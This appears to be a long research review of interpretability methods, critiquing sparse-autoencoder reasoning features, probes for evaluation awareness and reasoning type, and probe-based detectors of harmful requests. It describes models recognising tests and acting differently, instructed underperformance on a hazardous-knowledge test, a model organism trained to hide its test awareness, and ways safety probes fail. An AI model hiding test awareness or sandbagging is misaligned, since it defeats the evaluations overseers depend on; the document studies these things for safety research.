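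The study has 22 configurations, each combining a model, a layer, a collection of reasoning texts and a way of ranking features. The main experiment uses 14 of these, covering three layers each of Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B and one layer of the R1-style Llama model. Each layer is paired with two collections of chains of thought, one on hard maths problems and one on general questions. The ordinary text came from the Pile.

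For every text, the researchers recorded each feature's highest activation. They then ranked the features by *Cohen's d*, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread within the groups:

*d* = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation.

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The paper kept the 100 features with the highest *d* in each configuration. Their average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across configurations, so they did distinguish the two kinds of text.

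Each text was at most 64 tokens long, whereas a full chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens and often opens with a plan. The ranking may therefore have favoured features for planning phrases over features for what comes later.

Next, the researchers found the tokens that activated each candidate most strongly in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary passages, usually three tokens or one or two short phrases. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as at the start or scattered through the passage, and compared the feature's activation with its activation on 500 unaltered passages. They classified each feature by the largest of the eight effects. The following totals are for the 1,400 candidates across the 14 main configurations (some features are on more than one list).

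| Effect of the inserted words | Cohen's *d* | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded at least slightly in individual configurations. The range was 43% to 96% in the other eight configurations, which used different models or ranking methods.

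Taking the best of eight attempts inflates these effects a little, but with samples of 500, chance would rarely produce a *d* of 0.2. The comparison with untouched passages is a bigger weakness, because it doesn't show how a feature would respond to three unrelated words inserted in the same places. A response to certain words, especially a small one, also doesn't rule out that the feature responds to other things.

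Ma and colleagues give activation levels for one configuration. In it, the inserted words closed 94% of the gap in mean activation between ordinary and reasoning text, but only 36% of the gap in median activation. A minority of very active features probably account for most of the change in the mean.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

The features that ignored the inserted words might have responded to meaning or just to longer patterns of wording. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these features from each main configuration, 248 in total, and used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples.

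Gemini received the tokens and passages that activated a feature most and proposed what pattern the feature detected. It then wrote five passages that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the reasoning passages that kept the meaning but changed the wording. A passage without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the highest activation on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted against it if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping early once three passages and three paraphrases had counted against the feature, and then judged the feature on all the evidence.

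It judged none of the 248 features to be genuine reasoning features, and was highly confident about 236 of them. It also rejected all 126 features it examined in the other eight configurations.

One feature in Gemma-3-4B, for example, was very active on step-by-step solutions to simple arithmetic problems, such as how many marbles Olivia has after finding two more. It was just as active on a passage that began "First, I need to wipe the table." But it hardly responded to a paraphrase of the marble solution that began "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally." The arithmetic was the same, so the feature was evidently responding to the phrase "First, I need to".

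Other counterexamples are less convincing. In one passage that was supposed to contain no reasoning, the narrator looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom, which many people would call reasoning. Some of the paraphrases also leave out the reasoning and state only a conclusion, such as where ethical risks in AI development are greatest. A feature that tracks reasoning should be active on the bookshelf passage and inactive on a conclusion alone, so these examples count against a feature for behaving correctly. Klein found a similar problem with edits written by a language model, and here the model that wrote the examples also gave the verdict.

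### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect autoencoders to pick up cues. Suppose that the activations during reasoning have a constant part and a varied part:

*h* = *a* · *v* + *b* · *g*.

Here *v* is the direction of a cue that accompanies all reasoning, such as the word "wait", and *a* is its strength. The varied part, *g*, represents everything that differs between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and choice of steps. It is random, spreads evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, and has an average squared length of 1, so *b* sets its size.

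A common type of sparse autoencoder minimises the squared error of its reconstruction plus a penalty, λ times the sum of its feature activities. If it already has one feature for every direction and could reproduce *h* perfectly without the penalty, the best solution reduces every activity by λ/2 and sets any smaller than that to zero. The cue loses λ/2 only once and keeps a strength of *a* − λ/2. The varied part consists of many small activities, most of which become zero.

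The theorem limits how much of the varied part survives. On average, its remaining energy (squared length) is at most

*b*² · 2φ(*u*) / *u*, where *u* = λ√(*k* − 1) / (2*b*),

and φ(*u*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *u*. That height falls very quickly as *u* grows, so variation over many dimensions is almost entirely lost.

For example, if λ/*b* = 0.4 and 100 dimensions vary, then *u* = 0.4 × 10 / 2 = 2 and φ(2) is about 0.054, so at most about 5% of the varied part's energy survives (the exact formula in the proof gives 1.2%). A cue that starts with the same total energy, *a* = *b*, keeps 80% of its strength and therefore 64% of its energy. With 10 varying dimensions, about 32% of the varied part would survive.

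The theorem proves that sparsity favours whatever is constant over whatever varies, but it assumes that the wording is constant and the reasoning varies. If a language model had a constant internal signal for "working through a problem", the autoencoder would keep it as easily as it keeps "wait".

The result also depends on the kind of autoencoder. Many enforce sparsity by keeping only the *K* largest activities, and Ma and colleagues prove a separate bound for these. With 100 varying dimensions, that bound exceeds 100% once *K* reaches 8, so it rules nothing out. The Qwen autoencoders from He and colleagues use a *K* of 192. Ma and colleagues reasonably present the theorem only as motivation for their experiments.

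### Whether any feature could pass

Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text. It must not respond to text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning. It should remain stable when the wording changes but the logic does not. A persistent search could find exceptions for almost any feature, though each condition sounds fair.

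Suppose a feature handled 90% of Gemini's texts correctly. Ten rounds would test it on up to 50 texts of each kind. If its errors were independent, there would be about a 79% chance of at least three errors on each kind, so a fairly good feature would usually fail.

However, most of the features failed much sooner. Of the 153 for which the paper reports the number of rounds, three quarters failed within two rounds, or at most ten texts of each kind. A feature that was 90% reliable would have had less than a 1% chance of failing that quickly. The features were therefore much less reliable than that, at least on texts designed to make them fail.

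Ma and colleagues did not run their procedure on a feature that researchers already accept as real, such as one for French text or Python code. If Gemini could quickly find counterexamples to such features too, the failure of all 248 candidates would be weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

Some accepted features would probably miss some paraphrases. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured a feature's *sensitivity*, which is how often it activates on new texts similar to those known to activate it. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked for ten more like them, and counted how many of the new ones activated it. They used passages instead of written descriptions of the features because the descriptions can be wrong.

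In Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features, but 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. Some features did far worse than average. Of 1,347 features that scored well on an automatic test of interpretability, all from one of the largest autoencoders, 82 missed at least half of the new texts, and 23 missed at least 80%.

In a blinded comparison, human judges rated 79% of the texts a feature missed as indistinguishable from its known examples, compared with 83% of the passages that activated it, so poor writing does not seem to explain the misses. One known cause is *feature absorption*, where a mathematics feature, for example, stays inactive on algebra because a narrower algebra feature is active instead. A feature that misses a paraphrase is therefore not necessarily tied to particular words.

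This probably does not change the conclusion about many of Ma and colleagues' candidates. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.92 misses about 8% of texts, whereas most of the candidates missed at least 30% of the paraphrases. Most of Ma and colleagues' autoencoders also had only 16,384 features, and Tian and colleagues found fewer misses in smaller autoencoders. But the comparison is imperfect, because Tian and colleagues' new texts could reuse the vocabulary of the originals, while the paraphrases had to avoid it. Tian and colleagues also left out rare features and those that needed a longer context. An accepted feature might therefore do worse on the paraphrases than Tian and colleagues' averages suggest.

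### Steering that lowers accuracy

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment. They amplified the three top-ranked features from one layer of Gemma-3-12B, one at a time, and tested the model on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
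| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract calls these changes minimal, but a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a model that scores 13.6% probably often fails to give a usable answer. The amplification may have been too strong for this model. Galichin and colleagues used the same setting, twice the feature's maximum activation, with a different model and different features, and saw no comparable damage.

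Ma and colleagues don't rely on this experiment, because they think steering cannot show what a feature represents. Amplifying a feature for "wait" makes a model write "wait" more often, which may lead it to check its work and get more answers right. The feature would then improve the model's reasoning even though it only represents a word. Likewise, lower accuracy under steering doesn't show that a feature has nothing to do with reasoning.

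Ma and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with He and colleagues' results. A feature can reliably make a model start reasoning because it promotes a typical opening such as "Let". That would be enough for someone who wants better answers without changing the prompt, but someone who wants to detect reasoning in unfamiliar wording would need to know that the feature still activates when the text is paraphrased.

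### Reasoning spread over many features

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual features found by contrastive selection. They do not rule out that a feature responds to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning is spread over many features so that no single one tracks it.

In the Gemma-3 models, the top 100 candidate features from the maths texts and the top 100 from the general questions had only 11 to 32 in common. He et al. found a similar pattern with three benchmarks, where any two lists of 25 candidates shared between 4 and 11. A feature for reasoning in general should appear on every list. The low overlap suggests that much of what the method finds is particular to each corpus, which fits the cue-based explanation, but it would also be expected if different problems used different groups of features, as in the distributed explanation.

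*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) compares the features that models use on the same maths problems when they reason at length and when they answer directly. Extended reasoning relied on a small set of strongly active features, while direct answers drew on a broader and more variable set. If this pattern holds, searching for single features would be least likely to work when the model reasons without writing down its steps. But the two modes also produce different wording, so the features found in extended reasoning would need the same tests with inserted words and paraphrases.

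The usual autoencoders process one token at a time, which may also be too small a unit, because the direction of an argument may only become clear over a whole step. For this reason, *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* proposes training autoencoders on complete reasoning steps.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes a way to infer a feature's role without a reasoning corpus. The method uses the model's weights to calculate which words the feature makes the model more likely to produce. In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of words, such as variants of "cold", though the exact share depends on the chosen cut-offs. Liu and Deng confirmed the effect by removing features from the computation. For a candidate reasoning feature, the method could show whether it mainly promotes "wait"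 or "let", without comparing two kinds of text. If the feature promoted no particular words, researchers would still have to find out what it does.

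## Probes that read the format of a prompt

Unlike an autoencoder feature, a probe is trained to detect a chosen property, but it can still learn something else that correlates with the label. This seems to have happened with probes for two abstract properties: whether a model has recognised a test, and which kind of reasoning a problem calls for. In both cases the labels coincided with the format and source of the prompts.

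### Probes for evaluation awareness

Developers test language models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them. The tests are much less useful if a model can recognise them and behave differently, an ability that researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Researchers can measure it by asking the model whether a prompt looks like a test, but the question itself introduces the idea of testing. A probe avoids this problem by reading the model's activations.

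Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built such probes for Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. To make their preferred probe, they recorded the model's activations on about 200 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the average difference as the probe's direction. They tested it on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset benchmark, some typical of testing and others of real use. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 at its best layer, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. The researchers concluded that the probe had learned something meaningful about evaluation and was not exploiting spurious correlations.

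In four sets of prompts that test models for deception, the probe classified as test-like 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading scenario, 94% in a set about hiding abilities, 81% in a role-playing set and 37% in a set about lying for a reward. If the model also classifies these prompts as test-like, its honesty in such tests may be weak evidence of its honesty in use.

Other probes seemed to confirm the finding. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that probes could distinguish reasoning passages that showed awareness of a test from those that didn't, with 92.7% to 95.4% accuracy. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that awareness grew steadily with size, so developers could forecast the problem in models they had not yet built.

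Nguyen and colleagues noticed, though, that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that it mistook some users' maths questions for tests. Steering with the probes also had little effect. When the researchers told the model to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while telling it in the prompt that it was now deployed recovered 83%.

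The 400 benchmark prompts were a bigger problem, because the "testing" prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are real requests from users. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.993. The words "choice" and "would" predicted a testing prompt, while "write" and "message" predicted a deployment prompt. The baselines for length and special characters had therefore missed almost all of the surface difference. This doesn't prove that the probe relied on vocabulary, since the classifier was trained on these labels and the probe wasn't. But any direction related to format or source would do well on this benchmark.

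Noël also tested meaningless directions, made in the same way as the yes-or-no probe except that a coin flip decided which answer to each question counted as "yes". In four Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, these directions reached 70% to 116% of the scores that Archit Manek had published for the real ones. (The score is the AUROC's distance from 0.5, in either direction, at the best layer.) With dozens of layers to choose from, a meaningless direction will often do well at one of them by luck. Nguyen and colleagues' random direction had only one layer, so it was an easier baseline to beat. However, Noël tested much smaller models than they did, and some of the real directions clearly beat the meaningless ones.

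### Crossing purpose with format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses a *two-by-two design* to separate a prompt's purpose from its format. The design has one group of prompts for each combination of purpose (evaluation or everyday use) and format (structured or free-form).

The structured evaluation prompts were questions from three standard benchmarks. The free-form everyday prompts were opening requests from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots. For the third group, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems. The fourth group was meant as evaluation in a conversational format and used the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

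Devbunova first trained a standard probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using only the benchmark questions and the ordinary requests. The benchmark questions were typically about twice as long, so Devbunova sampled requests to match their lengths, which left 1,076 of each. Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

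| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe relied on format in both new groups, with nearly the same result at every layer reported, from 8 to 31. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template and not to a formal style.

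These tests are sensitive to small, unintended details. DeepSeek sometimes filled in an answer when it rewrote a request. The standard probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as evaluation with those answers left in, but 94% to 95% after Devbunova removed them.

Devbunova's experiment shows that a probe trained on benchmark questions and chat will probably learn the format. It is weaker evidence about Nguyen and colleagues' probe, which Devbunova did not test. That probe was trained on yes-or-no questions with identical wording, in a much larger model.

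### What the repaired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the difference between evaluation and everyday use, because its error on the rewritten requests fell from 94.5% to 7.2%. But the design, which separates purpose from format, doesn't separate it from source. All the everyday prompts come from ShareGPT, directly or through DeepSeek, and all the evaluation prompts come from four benchmarks. A probe that recognised ShareGPT material and DeepSeek's way of writing a multiple-choice question could do just as well. The 20% of prompts held out for testing come from the same sources, so testing on them can't rule this out.

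The perfect score on MuTual is a reason to suspect this. The opening line of a conversation contains no test question, so it's hard to see how the model could infer that it is being evaluated. MuTual lines are also shorter than the other prompts, and Devbunova matched lengths only between the benchmark questions and the ordinary requests. The rewritten requests have the opposite problem. A reader can't distinguish a user's question with four answer options from a test question, and only its origin makes it an everyday request. In both groups, the label describes where a prompt came from more than anything the model could infer about its purpose.

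A fairer test would use evaluation prompts from a new source. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. A general detector of evaluation should have flagged some of them, unless the model represents them as real requests. This is possible because they resemble requests a user might type, so the result doesn't show whether the second probe learned to detect a prompt's purpose or its source. But it doesn't support the claim that the probe learned to detect purpose.

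### Matched prompt pairs

Another way to keep format out of a probe is to train it on *matched pairs* of prompts that share topic, style and length and differ only in the property of interest. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 such pairs from earlier work on steering. One prompt in a pair might begin "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The probe's direction is the difference in activations between the two prompts, averaged over the pairs.

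The researchers built this probe for six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and tested it on real chatbot requests and prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. At the best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 in every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at all layers. The researchers also steered four models towards the evaluation side. Three then mentioned testing more often, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and the fourth gave irregular results.

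This is better evidence than a probe trained on benchmarks and chat can give, because the 16 pairs are unlikely to have taught the probe to recognise multiple-choice questions. The test prompts still differed in topic, style and length, as the researchers acknowledge. A direction for "evaluator" may overlap with one for long or artificial prompts, in which case it would separate MASK from chat even if the model were unaware of a test. In one model, averaging the probe's score over the whole prompt reversed its sign between benchmarks, so MASK prompts scored as more like everyday use than the users' requests did. Steering towards the words "AI evaluator" may also just make a model write about evaluators, much as amplifying a feature for "wait" makes it write "wait".

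Matching doesn't control for the wording of the two framings, which strongly affects the resulting direction. Noël wrapped identical tasks in six evaluation framings and six everyday ones, and built a direction from each of the 36 combinations. The directions were almost identical when only the tasks changed (a cosine similarity of 0.9995), but their similarity averaged only 0.37 when the framing changed.

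The scores varied just as much. Across the four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the framing, and was positive for 21 framings and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but Noël found both signs again in two other model families. Correcting for the choice of the best layer lowered the correlation behind the reported growth with size across 15 models only from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël could not check whether that growth would hold with different wording.

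### Whether the model itself goes by format

A probe for evaluation awareness is supposed to detect when the model represents a prompt as a test, whether or not it is one. If the model represents every multiple-choice question as a test, a probe that classifies requests rewritten in that format as tests is accurate about the model, even though it mislabels the prompts.

There is some evidence that smaller models do use format to judge whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) used Devbunova's four groups of prompts to test the models' own answers. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Devbunova had probed, scored an AUROC of 0.491 on these prompts, down from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts. It recognised over 90% of the benchmark questions as tests but hardly ever recognised the rewritten requests as everyday use. The best of the 32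 models tested reached 0.622. These scores probably understate the models' ability, because a model loses marks for treating a MuTual opening line as ordinary conversation. But the answers on structured prompts agree with the standard probe. Models also cite format when they explain their answers. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) found that format and artificial-looking inputs made up over 90% of the reasons given by models below 5 billion parameters and about 60% of those given by models near 12 billion.

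Nayan and colleagues think that a model's activations contain information that its answers don't reveal. They trained a probe on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested it on rewritten versions of other prompts from the same dataset. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even though the rewriting cut the accuracy of one model's own answers from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that the internal signal doesn't depend on format. But Noël could separate this dataset's two classes by counting words, and a paraphrase may keep much of the difference in subject and vocabulary between them. Testing the same probe on another dataset would be more convincing.

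None of these studies recorded whether the model took a particular prompt for a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create such a record in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained it to keep adding the sign but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. With no further instructions, the model added the sign to 91% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, 8% of its answers to users' requests and none of its answers on HarmBench. Telling the model that it was in an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94%, so the sign did not depend on format alone.

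None of ten linear probes, including one built from the same 16 matched pairs, could reliably predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. Yet the direction from those pairs was the most effective for steering the model. The probes' failure isn't conclusive for ordinary models, because the researchers built the probes on the original Qwen model, and the extra training may have changed how the model represents tests. The training also paired the sign with benchmarks and its absence with users' requests, so the sign may partly reflect where a prompt came from.

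### A probe for three kinds of reasoning

*Deduction* draws conclusions that must follow from the premises, *induction* generalises from examples, and *abduction* looks for the best explanation of some evidence. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model represents these three kinds of reasoning differently. Their study compared kinds of reasoning with each other, whereas the search for reasoning features compared reasoning with other text. They gave Qwen3-14B 750 problems, 250 of each kind.

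A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But all the deductive problems came from one benchmark (LogiQA 2.0), all the inductive ones from another (ARC-Challenge) and all the abductive ones from a third (αNLI). Labelling the problems by benchmark therefore gives the same three groups, so a probe trained to identify the benchmark was necessarily 100% accurate too. The abductive problems also differed in format, with two answer options instead of four.

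The number of options can't fully explain the probe's accuracy, because the probe still separated the deductive from the inductive problems almost perfectly. The paper reports that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. This looks like a mistake, since such a classifier could identify every abductive problem and guess correctly on half of the rest, for a score of about 67%.

### Regressing out known cues

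Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the cues from the activations by *regressing them out*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe each problem by its cues, here its source, its number of options and the length of the model's response.
2. For each of the 5,120 numbers in the model's activations, fit a linear formula that predicts the number from the cues.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual activation. What remains is the *residual*, the part that the cues don't predict.
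4. Train a new probe on the residuals.

The new probe was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The researchers concluded that format explained all of the separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remained.

The test could hardly have come out any other way. Suppose that the activations for a problem from benchmark *k* are

*h* = *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ + *e*,

where *s*ₖ is the contribution of the benchmark's wording and format, *r*ₖ is the contribution of its kind of reasoning, and *e* is whatever varies from problem to problem. Every problem in the benchmark has the same *s*ₖ and the same *r*ₖ, so the regression can only estimate their sum. It subtracts both and leaves *e*. All three groups of residuals then have the same average, and the best a logistic probe (the type used here) can do with equal averages is to make the same prediction for every problem. Its accuracy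 would have fallen to about a third even if the model represented deduction, induction and abduction perfectly.

The experiment therefore shows that 100% accuracy was no evidence for a representation of reasoning type, which was already clear from the choice of benchmarks. It can't show that there is no such representation. Sahoo and colleagues admit that their method may remove genuine signal, and suggest that future work regress out only the number of options and the length. That would remove less of the reasoning signal, but if the probe stayed accurate, its accuracy could still come from differences in vocabulary between the benchmarks.

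The paper offers two further pieces of evidence that the model reasons in much the same way on all three kinds of problem. The first compares the model's written reasoning with a short description of each kind. The reasoning was closest to the intended description 42.5% of the time. The paper calls this only marginally above the 33.3% expected by chance, but with several hundred problems, a nine-point difference is very unlikely to be luck. The difference could reflect different reasoning or just different subject matter.

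The other is a steering experiment on at most 15 problems that the model had got wrong. Adding the direction from one kind of reasoning to another corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions, a difference of about one problem. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the real one, which gives a *p*-value of (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.286. With only 20 random directions, the real one would have had to beat all of them to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. An experiment this small could easily miss a real effect, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that steering confirms the absence of a functional link.

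### Breaking a confound by design or by statistics

Devbunova dealt with confounds by creating prompts whose format didn't match their purpose, which made it possible to tell which of the two a probe followed. Sahoo and colleagues left their data unchanged and tried to subtract the confounding cue. Subtraction can work only to the extent that the cue and the concept already vary separately in the data.

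If a concept and a cue have a correlation of ρ, regressing out the cue leaves 1 − ρ² of the variance that the concept contributes to the activations. In Klein's biographies, where gender matched occupation 90% of the time, the correlation would be 0.8 if both were evenly split. Regressing out gender would then leave 36% of the variance from occupation. A probe might still detect occupation, but a drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret. For reasoning type and benchmark, ρ is 1, so regressing out the benchmark removes all the variance from reasoning type.

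Creating new prompts also has drawbacks. DeepSeek's rewriting added a cue, and Devbunova varied the format but not the source. With several unrelated sources for each of the four groups, a researcher studying evaluation awareness could train a probe on some sources and test it on the rest. For reasoning, Sahoo and colleagues suggest comparing different types of problem within LogiQA, or writing problems of all three kinds with the same layout, number of options and range of vocabulary.

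## Detectors of harmful requests and a word-counting baseline

In public datasets, whether a request is harmful is also closely tied to its source. Many collections of harmful requests contain no harmless ones, and researchers usually take harmless requests from separate collections written for other purposes. A probe trained on both could learn to recognise harmful intent, or it could learn only to tell the collections apart.

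Several studies in 2024 and 2025 favoured the first interpretation. They plotted a language model's activations for both kinds of request, found two clearly separate groups, and concluded that the model represents the difference between harmful and harmless content. Other researchers trained probes on such activations and proposed using the probes as safety filters, which require very little extra computation because the model already computes the activations.

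Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested the claim on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the last layer's activations at the end of each request and trained standard classifiers, called probes, on them. When the training and test requests came from the same collections, the probes were over 98% accurate.

The researchers then trained probes on harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection and harmful requests from one of two other collections, and tested them on three collections not used in training. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly as harmless. But they detected at most 43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and at most 31% of those in HarmBench, and some probes detected almost none.

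A badly placed threshold does not fully explain the low detection rates. It could produce them even if a probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, but with one of the two harmful training sets, the probes for six of the seven models flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of the harmless Dolly prompts.

### Counting words

To find out how much the original 98% meant, Wang and colleagues trained a much simpler classifier on the text alone. *Naive Bayes* counts how often each word occurs in the harmful and harmless training requests. For a new request, it starts from the overall odds of harm and multiplies them by one ratio for every word:

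P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless).

For example, if "steal" makes up one in 1,000 words of the harmful requests and one in 50,000 words of the harmless ones, each "steal" multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 50. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent, so it ignores their order. Wang and colleagues also ran versions that count sequences of two or three words.

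Naive Bayes was 84% to 100% accurate within the pairs of collections, and usually above 95%. These datasets can therefore be classified almost perfectly without a language model, so a probe's high accuracy on them is no evidence that the model represents harmfulness.

A word-counting baseline that matches the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the probe uses the same words. Klein's detectors of surgeons and nurses, for example, reached the same accuracy in different ways. A better comparison would test the probe on requests that the word counter gets wrong. If the probe gets those right, it must be using something else.

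Wang and colleagues did find that a probe on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, was 94% to 98% accurate within datasets. Like the last-layer probes, it did badly on AdvBench when trained on other collections. This makes simple cues a more plausible explanation, although the last layer could still contain information that the probes there did not use. (Fixed word vectors, which represent a word identically in every sentence, are another baseline of this kind.)

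The baseline also doesn't show that the models lack a concept of harm. When the researchers asked three of the models whether a request was malicious, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful requests and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones. Word counts are enough to classify nearly all the requests in these collections, so this test has the same weakness as the original test of the probes. But unlike the probes, the models' answers weren't fitted to these labels, so they were less likely to depend on accidental patterns in the collections.

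### Harmless requests in the same sentence form

In their most direct test, Wang and colleagues separated harm from sentence form by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and number of words. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then ran the rewritten requests through probes trained on the original harmful collections and on either Alpaca or Dolly.

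The probes' accuracy on the rewritten requests, meaning the share they correctly classified as harmless, was only 8% to 37%. They flagged the other 63% to 92% as malicious. A table caption in the paper confusingly says that the probes "maintain high accuracy on cleaned malicious content", which would be true only if flagging a harmless request counted as correct. The main text describes the same figures as a collapse in accuracy, with the probes misclassifying harmless requests as malicious.

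This is good evidence that the probes relied heavily on features the rewriting had left in place. But the results probably overstate how often the probes would flag ordinary requests. GPT-4o was instructed to use replacements that looked or sounded like the originals, and one suggested change was from "launder money" to "lauder clothes", which is close to nonsense. The HarmBench percentages also come in steps of half a point, which implies about 200 rewritten requests, far more than a 20% test split would contain, so the test probably included near-copies of requests the probes had seen in training.

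Next, the researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase the rewritten requests, so that they kept their harmless meaning but changed their phrasing.

| Model | Collection | Rewritten requests called harmless | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 21.0% | 98.0% |
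| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The meaning had hardly changed, so the difference must come mostly from the phrasing. Wang and colleagues also say that the probes now correctly classified the requests as harmless. But probes of this kind had also classified most harmful requests from unfamiliar collections as harmless, so they may classify anything unlike the harmful requests they were trained on that way.

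The rewriting had removed the alarming words, so the probes did not need them to flag a request. To see whether such words also matter, the researchers tested the probes on the harmless half of XSTest, which has questions such as "How to kill a Python process" (stop a computer program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words, which is plausible, but sentence form could have contributed here too. Changing only the alarming word in these questions would show how much each factor matters.

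### What the training data left out

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". The problem could instead come from training data with too few harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones. If so, phrasing and harm were confounded, like Spanish and code in the first example, and better training examples might fix the problem.

The paper's evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The researchers replaced their classifier with logistic regression and a small neural network, and both still classified only about 23% to 30% of the rewritten requests as harmless. But they trained both on the same collections, so the data may have caused the errors each time. They also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that the original and rewritten requests overlapped. Such a plot shows only the largest differences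 between activations, so a real difference in harmfulness could be too small to appear.

A direct test would be to add harmless rewrites to the training data and try the retrained probe on other requests. The rewrites would stop phrasing from predicting the label, but alarming words would still predict it, so even Naive Bayes might pass. The training data would also need harmless requests that contain those words, like the ones in XSTest.

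### Probes trained on broader data

Researchers who build probes for actual use have largely taken this approach. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data included harmless security questions that superficially resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software vulnerability. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled these questions.

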